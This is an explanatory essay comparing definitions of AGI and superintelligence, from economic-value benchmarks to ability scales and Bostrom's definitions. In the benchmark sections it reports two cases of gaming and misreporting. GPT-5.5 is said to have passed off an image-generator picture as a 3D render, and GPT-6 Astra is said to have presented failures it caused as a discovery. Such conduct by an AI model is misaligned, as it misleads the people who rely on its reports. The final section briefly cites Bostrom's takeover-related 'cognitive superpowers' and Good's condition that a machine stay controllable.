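Because automation changes prices, a system can stop doing most of the economically valuable work without losing any ability. Suppose people pay $100 for all the work in some economy, and a new, sufficiently autonomous system can do $60 of it. By the charter's wording, the system is AGI. Firms then start to use it, and competition cuts the price of that work from $60 to $10, while the remaining work still costs $40. The system now does $10 of the $50 worth of work, or a fifth by value.

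| Situation | Value of work the system can do | Value of other work | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $60 | $40 | 60% |
| Price falls, people buy the same amounts | $10 | $40 | 20% |
| Price falls, people buy six times as much of the automated work | $60 | $40 | 60% |
| Price falls, people spend the savings on other work | $10 | $90 | 10% |

The system is the same in all four rows. Its share depends on how buyers use their money, which nobody can learn by testing the system.

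Something similar happened in farming. More than half of England's workers once farmed. Machines now do most of what those workers did, and farming has become a small part of the economy. Tractors and harvesters do most of what used to be the economically valuable work in England, but it would be odd to say that they do most of the economically valuable work there now.

One way to make the charter's wording precise is to count the share of value that AI's work would still have after the economy adjusts, but this raises the threshold a great deal. If automation cuts the price of the work it takes over to a sixth, as in the example, and people go on buying the same amounts, a system has to do about $86 of the original $100 of work to account for half the remaining value. That work would then be worth a little over $14, about the same as the work left to people. If automation cuts prices to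 a hundredth, the system has to do just over $99 of the original $100. The cheaper a system is to use, the more it has to do to qualify, which is strange for a definition based on usefulness.

The adjusted share could also mislead people about what to expect. If AI did all office work for almost nothing while manual labor remained scarce and expensive, most income would go to manual workers, so the AI would not count as AGI. People in that economy might find this reasonable, since machines could not do most of the jobs they saw around them. But an earlier forecast of "no AGI" would have misled office workers who relied on it.

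A simple remedy is to fix the list of jobs, and what they pay, at a particular date. Statisticians do something similar when they measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods in different years. If the list dates from 2018, the year of the charter, a system that could do $60 worth of every $100 of work on it would stay at 60 per cent however prices changed later. This is probably the best reading of "most", because it measures the system's ability and because people asking in advance want to know how much of the work already familiar to them a machine could do.

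The choice of date still matters. A list from 1800 would consist largely of farm work, and machines took over more than half of it long ago. The same will happen to a list from 2018. If machines take over a fifth of the remaining work each decade, they will pass the halfway mark in the fourth decade through ordinary progress, without anything people would recognise as the arrival of AGI.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took more than 6,000 tasks from a list of this kind, the US Department of Labor's O*NET catalogue of occupations, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI mostly improves continuously across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If that continues, AI will improve fairly smoothly past the point where it can do "most" work, and nothing special need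 happen there. The researchers included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so even a perfect result would not show that AI can do physical work such as roofing.

### How researchers measure useful work

No benchmark covers the whole economy, but several use work that people have done for pay. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, covers 44 largely digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, along with their own finished versions. Other professionals compare each finished version with an AI's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The best model scored just under 48 per cent when OpenAI released the benchmark, and in December 2025 OpenAI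 reported about 71 per cent for its model GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and earned them more than $140,000. The median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human judges compare the agent's product with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's version.

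GPT-5.2 scored 2.5 per cent on this index, or 6 projects out of 240, although it equalled or beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons. The best agent had also scored 2.5 per cent when the index first appeared, but scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent (38 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5. Part of the rise comes from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, while the others had $50.

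These percentages count every project equally. The average project earned nearly $600, about three times the median, so a few large commissions must account for much of the money. An agent that completes 15.8 per cent of the projects may therefore have done much more or much less than that share of the work by value. The uncertainty about "most" in the charter applies even to a list of 240 jobs.

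OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents completed, without human help, research tasks that the company's staff had given them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The estimated rate also varied by kind of task. It was 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

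One model scored 71 per cent on one measure of useful work and 2.5 per cent on another, and more recent agents have scored between 25 and 79 per cent on two kinds of task within a single company. Some of the difference comes from the kind of work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, whereas a freelance project may require an agent to operate professional software for 3D models, video or sound, which agents still do badly. In one project, the client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and untextured.

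The choice of judge also matters, since in that case only someone who opened the 3D file would notice the substitution. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with people about earlier models. The AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did, but still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI judge is therefore somewhat useful for comparing models, but of very little use for deciding whether one has reached a threshold such as "most".

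How tasks are selected for each measure is probably just as important. The freelance index uses a fixed list of projects, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give an agent and would sensibly choose ones they expect it to do well. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress, or learn which tasks suit them, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI warned that its figures do not isolate changes in capability. The figures also count only unaided success, which is close to the charter's "highly autonomous", and agents finish more tasks with help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports from OpenAI's earlier figures that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to step in at least once.

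On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate does not fall as projects get longer. Models still cannot do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours.

A high score on any of these measures would not show that a system could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go with greater real usefulness. But they argue that a high score would not mean AI could do a whole digital profession, because somebody has already defined each task and gathered what it needs. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* calls the missing element "messiness". In a job, the instructions are often ambiguous and the outcome matters more than the steps, so a system that replaced the worker would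 have to pursue a goal and work out the steps for itself. The goal would still be the employer's, and a system would get no credit on any of these measures for asking whether the work was worth doing.

To approximate a real job more closely, the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models met 65 per cent of the criteria for a human employee's work, but that a manager would have rejected or returned the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which left 22 per cent of the runs without an answer, and then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models,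 and again none met the standard for employees.

Hong and her colleagues also removed one task from their test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it well enough. This is sensible in a test meant to show what models still can't do. But if testers keep removing tasks that have become easy, the score could stay below 100 per cent for as long as there is any work AI can't do, even while AI takes over most of the original list. A fixed list, however, becomes outdated as the market changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is already shifting as AI use grows.

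### Unpaid work and separate narrow systems

Definitions that value work by its price leave out unpaid work. Looking after a small child adds to GDP when a nanny does it for a wage, but not when a parent does it at home. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, equivalent to two billion people working full time. Paid care counts for little because the wages are low. A system that could do most paid work but couldn't be trusted to look after a toddler might well be AGI by the charter's definition.

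GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both start from paid work, so in practice they leave out unpaid care. The charter's definition could include it, since the charter refers to valuable work without mentioning wages, and economists do put a value on unpaid care, for example by asking what it would cost to hire someone. The omission does little harm when forecasting unemployment, because nobody loses a wage when a machine takes over unpaid work. It is more serious for anyone who wants to know whether a machine can do what people do.

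Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of claims about AI, objects that usefulness definitions do not require generality. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, imagines companies automating every job one at a time, each with its own separate system. He grants that this would be impressive, but no system in the collection would be general. The charter's plural "systems" does nothing to exclude the case. Elsewhere, Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, adds that counting displaced jobs mixes facts about capital and wages with facts about cognition. (He has even less patience with defining AGI by profits, since the iPhone would have qualified long ago.)

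It is doubtful whether narrow systems could take over every job, because new jobs keep appearing and somebody has to build a system for each. If people build them, people still have valuable work that the machines can't do. If the machines build them, the collection as a whole can learn new work, which is much of what people mean by generality. This argument applies only to definitions that require machines to do every job. Under the charter's threshold of "most", a large collection of narrow systems might reach 51 per cent without being able to learn anything new. Nilsson seems to have seen this difficulty. His test would allow a separate program for each job, but he argued in the same 2005 paper that researchers should build general systems that people could teach to do any of them.

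Defenders of usefulness definitions can accept Marcus's point about the word "general" and reply that it misses the purpose of these definitions. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* responds to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. The essay largely agrees that intelligence is a collection of separate capabilities, but compares AGI to the word processor. People can know what a word processor is, and see that it transformed offices that once employed many typists, without a science of "word processing". Similarly, AGI would be a product that covers enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone. *Beyond the Turing Test* makes a related case for continuing to ask when computers will reach human level, even though that level is hard to define,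 because the answer would help people decide how to prepare.

This is a good defence, because governments need to know how much paid work machines will be able to do in order to plan taxes, pensions and schools. Losing a job to an accounting program also harms a bookkeeper just as much whether or not the program can write poetry.

But generality also affects what happens to her next. If a separate system automates each occupation, she has a chance to retrain for work that no system does yet, because each new system takes time to build. If one general system replaces her, it may be able to learn her next occupation faster than she can. Two economies that have each automated 60 per cent of the work on the 2018 list could therefore differ greatly in how soon they automate the other 40 per cent. So Marcus's objection matters even to people who care only about jobs, and a usefulness definition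 would serve them better if it also required that the same system could learn most of the work.

Preparing for lost jobs is only one reason to define AGI. In exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also from RAND, suggests that labour and education policy can be based on observed economic changes, which leave some time to respond. Safety measures have to be based on capabilities, because a system that is very good at attacking computer networks or designing pathogens could cause great harm while doing only a small fraction of the world's paid work.

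## AGI defined by breadth of ability or speed of learning

Ability definitions identify AGI by the range of a system's cognitive abilities or by how efficiently it learns, regardless of the economic value of its work. Nobody can test every ability, so anyone writing such a definition has to choose which ones to test and justify the choice.

### The Levels of AGI grid

The Google DeepMind scheme that classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" is known as Levels of AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, present it as a grid. The rows grade performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The columns grade generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. "Narrow" covers a single task or a clearly defined set, and "General" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of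 proteins, is in the top row of the narrow column because it outdoes the best scientists at that one task. A system in the top row of the general column would be a superintelligence. (Autonomy has a separate scale.)

A general system's grade is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, language models wrote short essays and simple code at the "Competent" level, but they were at the lower "Emerging" level on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so their overall grade was "Emerging".

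The word "most" is ambiguous here, as it was in OpenAI's charter. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent, but they decline to give a figure. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a system performs at the Expert level on 60, the Competent level on 25 and the Emerging level on 15. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If the required share is 80 per cent, it is a Competent AGI, and at 90 per cent it is an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks to include and whether a system must pass particular ones, such as learning a new skill. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for treating generality as all or nothing, unlike their own five-level scale.

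The standard is higher than "human-level" suggests, because the grid compares a system on each task only with adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent AGI therefore has to match the median translator at translating, the median chemist at chemistry and so on through most cognitive tasks, which no human could do. The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to such definitions because people are the standard example of general intelligence. One reply defends the high bar, arguing that most of what makes humanity impressive is done by people with abilities that most others lack. Another suggests comparing a system with the median person after a month's training in the task. That would be a fairer test of chess, since most people don't know the rules but could learn to play tolerably.

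### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) supply the list of tasks that the grid lacks. They define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least match those of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to decide which abilities matter. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people a variety of tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group points to a broad ability, such as reasoning or memory.

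Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 per cent of the total. A system has to score 100 per cent to count as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
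| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around a fixed meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
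| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each 10 per cent is divided into smaller parts. For reasoning, deduction is worth 2 points, induction 4, working out what other people know 2, planning 1, and adapting to unstated rules 1. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, half marks for induction, and none for adapting, for a total of 7 points.

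In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave only these two totals. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Anyone can score a newer model by hand using the task descriptions in the definition, although two graders may disagree.

The pass mark is stricter than the definition's wording. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 per cent represents somebody who has mastered everything tested, rather than somebody with a college degree. The sample questions cover calculus, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and many well-educated adults would get some of them wrong.

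A more serious difficulty is that the tests were designed for people. Someone who is strong in one broad ability tends to be strong in the others, so a short test can be enough to learn a good deal about a person. A machine may do well on the test and have none of the other abilities that usually accompany a good score in people, as the makers of chess programs discovered. Morris and colleagues also warn that psychological tests may not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person. Testing many abilities separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

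Long-term memory is a hard case. Developers often make up for a model's lack of it by giving the model a huge amount of text to read before each answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. But a product could keep good notes on every conversation and consult them, so that it can always recall what a user said yesterday. An employer would hardly care whether the model or the notes stored the information. Burnell and colleagues would test the product with its built-in tools, so its memory score could rise from zero without any change to the model.

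### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Adding up the scores lets a strength hide a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the arithmetic instead, using a family of averages:

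M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The system's scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p controls how far a high score can offset a low one. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, M is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. For a system that scores 50 on both, all three means are 50.

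Fourati averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5's from 58 per cent, the total Fourati gives, to 24 per cent.

The objection to plain addition is sound, but the exact figures mean little. The geometric mean of any list that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number, which gives the model a geometric mean of 16. If he had used 1 per cent, it would have been about 39. He also argues that 24 per cent is realistic because versions of GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Percentages on different tests aren't comparable, and GPT-5.5 has since scored 85 per cent on the same puzzles.

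In a 2026 framework that follows on from the grid, Burnell and colleagues propose giving each system a profile rather than a total score. The profile shows what percentage of a human sample the system outperforms on each of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition, and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking). This avoids having to weight the faculties against each other, but someone still has to combine several tasks into a score for each faculty. Good tests are also scarce for some of the faculties, including learning.

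### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

A system's score on an ability test partly depends on what was in its training data. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) point out in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that nobody thinks an adult is unintelligent because they can't answer questions about a subject they have never encountered. Similarly, a model may fail a test because it lacks the relevant knowledge rather than the ability, and it may pass because it saw the answers in training.

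In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, builds a definition around this problem. He argues that developers can make a system as skilled as they like by building knowledge into it or giving it more data. He imagines a program that stores a vast table of situations in a video game, each with the right move, and looks up the closest match. With enough entries, it could play almost any video game well but would be helpless at anything else. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

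For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *ARCLE* (2024) sets out the parts of his formula. In simplified form, each task that a system learns contributes:

weight × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs learn the same game equally well, with the same generalisation difficulty and 2 units of built-in knowledge each. One needs 8 units of experience and the other needs 98. The first scores ten times as high, although a test of skill would rank them equal.

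Chollet also designed a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the first version as nearly saturated, and two harder versions have followed. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, uses games that combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

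A system can score high on ARC without being highly intelligent by Chollet's formula, because the benchmark counts the puzzles solved without dividing by the amount of training data. A language model might solve as many puzzles as a child and still score far lower on the formula because it was trained on so much more. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed in September 2026, objects to current systems on similar grounds. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better.

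The AI researcher Pei Wang also defines intelligence by learning, but without a formula, as the capacity to adapt to an environment while having too little knowledge and too few resources. An intelligent system has limited memory, has to respond in time, and faces problems it wasn't prepared for. Hutter's perfect agent, AIXI, would not qualify, because it has unlimited computing power and never has to decide what to ignore. A model that stops learning when its training ends adapts only within a conversation, so it would qualify to a limited extent at best.

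Wang's definition comes closest to leaving usefulness out, since it includes no list of valuable tasks and no comparison with human workers. That omission makes it hard to use the definition to rank two systems that adapt to different things. If one robot learns to cross rough ground and another learns to calm frightened children, someone has to decide how to compare them before calling either robot more intelligent.

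### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, argue that researchers should give up AGI as a goal. They argue that people are not general and only seem so because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program can beat him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

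In a better example from Chollet, people can look at a small map of points and quickly draw something close to the shortest route through them all. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that follows one of the simplest possible rules. The two problems look alike, but only the first resembles something that human ancestors needed to do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that brains are extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, since Hassabis describes what a brain could do without those limits.

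Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is an intelligence capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also adapt to tasks outside the human range that "have utility". They measure it by how fast the system learns. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but speed alone doesn't correct for earlier training as his formula does, so a system that had already practised something very similar would appear to learn a new task almost at once.

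### What the "no free lunch" theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that true generality is impossible, based on a theorem David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. The theorem shows that any two methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average over all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

For example, suppose each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. One person opens the left box and then the middle one, and another opens the left box and then the right one. Each finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. No other rule for choosing the second box would do better, because the contents of the first box reveal nothing about the others.

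Suppose that whenever one of three boxes holds a prize, every box to its right does too. Only four arrangements fit this pattern, counting the one with no prizes. Someone who starts with the right-hand box finds a prize immediately in three of them, compared with one for someone who starts with the left-hand box. With twenty boxes, there are 1,048,576 possible arrangements, and just 21 fit the pattern. An average over every possible problem therefore consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to learn.

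The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem. But Chollet observed in 2019 that the tasks in our universe are not an even sample of conceivable ones, because physical laws make it a specialised environment. For example, a doctor's earlier patients give her useful information about the next one. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem doesn't imply that all agents score the same on it.

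The theorem doesn't favour learning over performance either. It applies to methods of finding solutions, so a fast learner has no advantage over a slow one when every possible problem counts equally. SAI avoids this only by limiting the tasks to those that people can do or that are useful. A definition of AGI can limit its tasks in the same way, and most do. Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that such a definition should not use the word "general". That objection to the name is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the goal is impossible.

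Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument about resources that doesn't depend on the theorem. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks, each task gets less, so a specialized system should perform better. Their main example is AlphaFold, which its developers built for one scientific problem. The argument is strongest when tasks have little in common, such as predicting protein structures and folding laundry, and much weaker when they overlap, since learning to read helps with thousands of other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share a structure, but add that it can also do harm. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues found AI improving on many text-based tasks at once, which suggests that those tasks, at least, overlap a lot.

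### The view that language models were already general

Goldfeder and colleagues' view implies that no system will ever qualify as AGI, but others think language models have qualified for years. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that they already did, because generality is the key property of AGI. As Morris and colleagues summarise the argument, the models of the time could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages, and learn a new task from a few examples.

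Agüera y Arcas told Musser in September 2026 that AGI arrived when machines "started to have language". Language models are trained only to predict the next word, but doing that well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He accepts that human language is more separate from reasoning, since people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. In his view, language models have no such division.

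Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can do mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet good enough, however general it is. Their own grid also puts the 2023 models in the general column, though at a low level. So both sides accept that the models were general but not very good at many things, and they differ over how good a general system has to be.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about newer models in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. They conclude that, "by reasonable standards", generally intelligent artificial systems now exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson summarises for the University of California San Diego, where three of the four authors work. The first tier is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold medals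 in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because so few people achieve it. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two.

*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* also assumes that people have general intelligence, and sets aside the view that nobody has it. This is fair if the aim is to test whether machines have what people have, but it does not answer Goldfeder and colleagues.

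Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that passing several of the tiers of tests shows only that a system can pass those tests. An olympiad medal is good evidence of wide ability in a teenager, who has had to learn everything in a few years, but weaker evidence in a system trained on a large part of the internet. *Turing cycles* (2026) adds that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "Artificial General Intelligence" as if they were the same. Many readers also take AGI to mean a system that can replace workers or threaten humanity, and none of the evidence in the first two tiers shows that a system can do either.

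Chen and colleagues have a good answer to the common objection that the models have poor memory. They hold that general intelligence comes in degrees and that many human qualities are not essential to it. A person who can no longer form lasting memories may be unable to hold a job, but few people would deny that they are intelligent. A model with the same gap could never score 100 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

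### How usefulness returns through the weights

Even with equal weights, a score depends on how the abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad human abilities by Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. McGrew's list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had counted them as one and given the resulting nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61 per cent instead of 57.

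Larger changes to the weights would change GPT-5's score more. It would be about 68 per cent if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total, and about 32 per cent if memory storage alone made up half. Someone who wants a tutor to answer exam questions might prefer the first set of weights, and someone who wants an assistant to work on the same project for a year might prefer the second. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists developed the underlying theory long before anyone wanted to judge AI, but the tests, weights and pass mark were chosen for that purpose, and that choice needs its own defence.

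The choice of abilities raises the same issue. McGrew's list also includes smell, touch and control of movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. That division might not seem obvious to a nurse or a cook, whose work depends on these abilities. Usefulness also plays a part in the human tests. Chollet notes that psychologists validate them partly by checking whether they predict things people value, such as success at school. He concludes that a valid measure of intelligence makes sense only in relation to human values.

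One of Morris and colleagues' six principles is that tests of AGI should use real-world tasks that people value, whether the value is economic, social or artistic. Burnell and colleagues likewise defend their ten faculties by saying that a system with a serious weakness in any of them would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues include utility in their definition of SAI but leave others to decide whether it means economic value, agreement within a society or something else. If it means economic value, SAI would have much the same difficulty with unpaid work as the charter.

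So most of these definitions exclude price more successfully than they exclude usefulness. Excluding price is still an improvement for some purposes, because comforting a child can then count as an ability even when nobody pays for it, and a system doesn't lose an ability when automation makes the work cheap. But a scale that omits prices needs some other basis for its weights. The scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use gives planning one point out of a hundred, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Most people would want planning to count for more, probably because of what planning is for.

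## Superintelligence defined by comparison with humans

Almost every definition of superintelligence contains a word such as "virtually" or "practically", so somebody has to decide at which tasks a superintelligence need not surpass people. Superintelligence might still seem easier to define than AGI, because the weight given to each task matters less. A system that far surpasses people at every task beats them however the tasks are weighted.

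### From Good's machine to Bostrom's intellect

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because "all" includes designing machines, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". However, his definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and nobody designs a modern computer alone. A machine could be a better designer than any single engineer and still do worse than an industry that employs thousands of them.

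Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Docility was a separate condition, so a machine could be ultraintelligent without being docile. Good was still hopeful about such machines, and a Roanoke College page of quotations includes his view that human survival depends on building one early.

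The philosopher Nick Bostrom changed his wording several times. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), he required it to vastly outperform those brains "in every significant cognitive domain". People usually quote the definition in his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, which requires an intellect to go far beyond "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Like Turing, Bostrom leaves out inner experience. He also allows the intellect to be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue.

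Bostrom later dropped wisdom from his 1998 definition of superintelligence. In 2009 he still counted it as part of intelligence, but his 2014 book treats it as a separate quality, the ability to get the important things approximately right. He writes that a society could be collectively superintelligent and still collapse because it neglected a threat to its existence. Separating wisdom from intelligence makes the danger he has in mind easier to state. A wise machine would presumably notice something wrong with turning the world into paperclips, so a machine that did it might not have met the 1998 definition.

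*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) similarly separates intelligence, the pursuit of a given goal, from wisdom, which includes asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. It adds that researchers have benchmarks for intelligence but, at best, a collection of cases for wisdom. A definition that required wisdom would therefore be hard to test.

### Whose interest selects the domains

The phrase "domains of interest" leaves open whose interest counts. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, and Bostrom grants that a zebrafish's intelligence suits its own needs extremely well. He sets such abilities aside because he is concerned with complex tasks that matter to humans, a perspective he calls anthropocentric.

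Different people care about different tasks. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom's argument about danger relies on: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. If a system far surpassed everyone at these six but was useless at comforting the bereaved, a security analyst would probably still call it a superintelligence, while a hospice worker might not. The word "virtually" obscures this disagreement because each of them can decide whether the missing ability is one of the few exceptions.

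Some exceptions are harmless, such as noughts and crosses, where two competent players always draw and so no machine can greatly exceed human performance. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, deals with such cases by requiring that, in every cognitive domain, a superintelligence be either far better than all humans or "optimal", meaning that nothing could do better. This makes "virtually" unnecessary, but it works best where there is a clear standard of success. A funeral speech can be judged only by its effect on the people who hear it, and they may disagree about which speech was best.

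Arbital also explains what it means to surpass people on questions nobody can answer exactly. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but no human should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light. The superintelligence would already have taken their lightness into account. Similarly, no human should be able to think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it chose.

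### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. One of these, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

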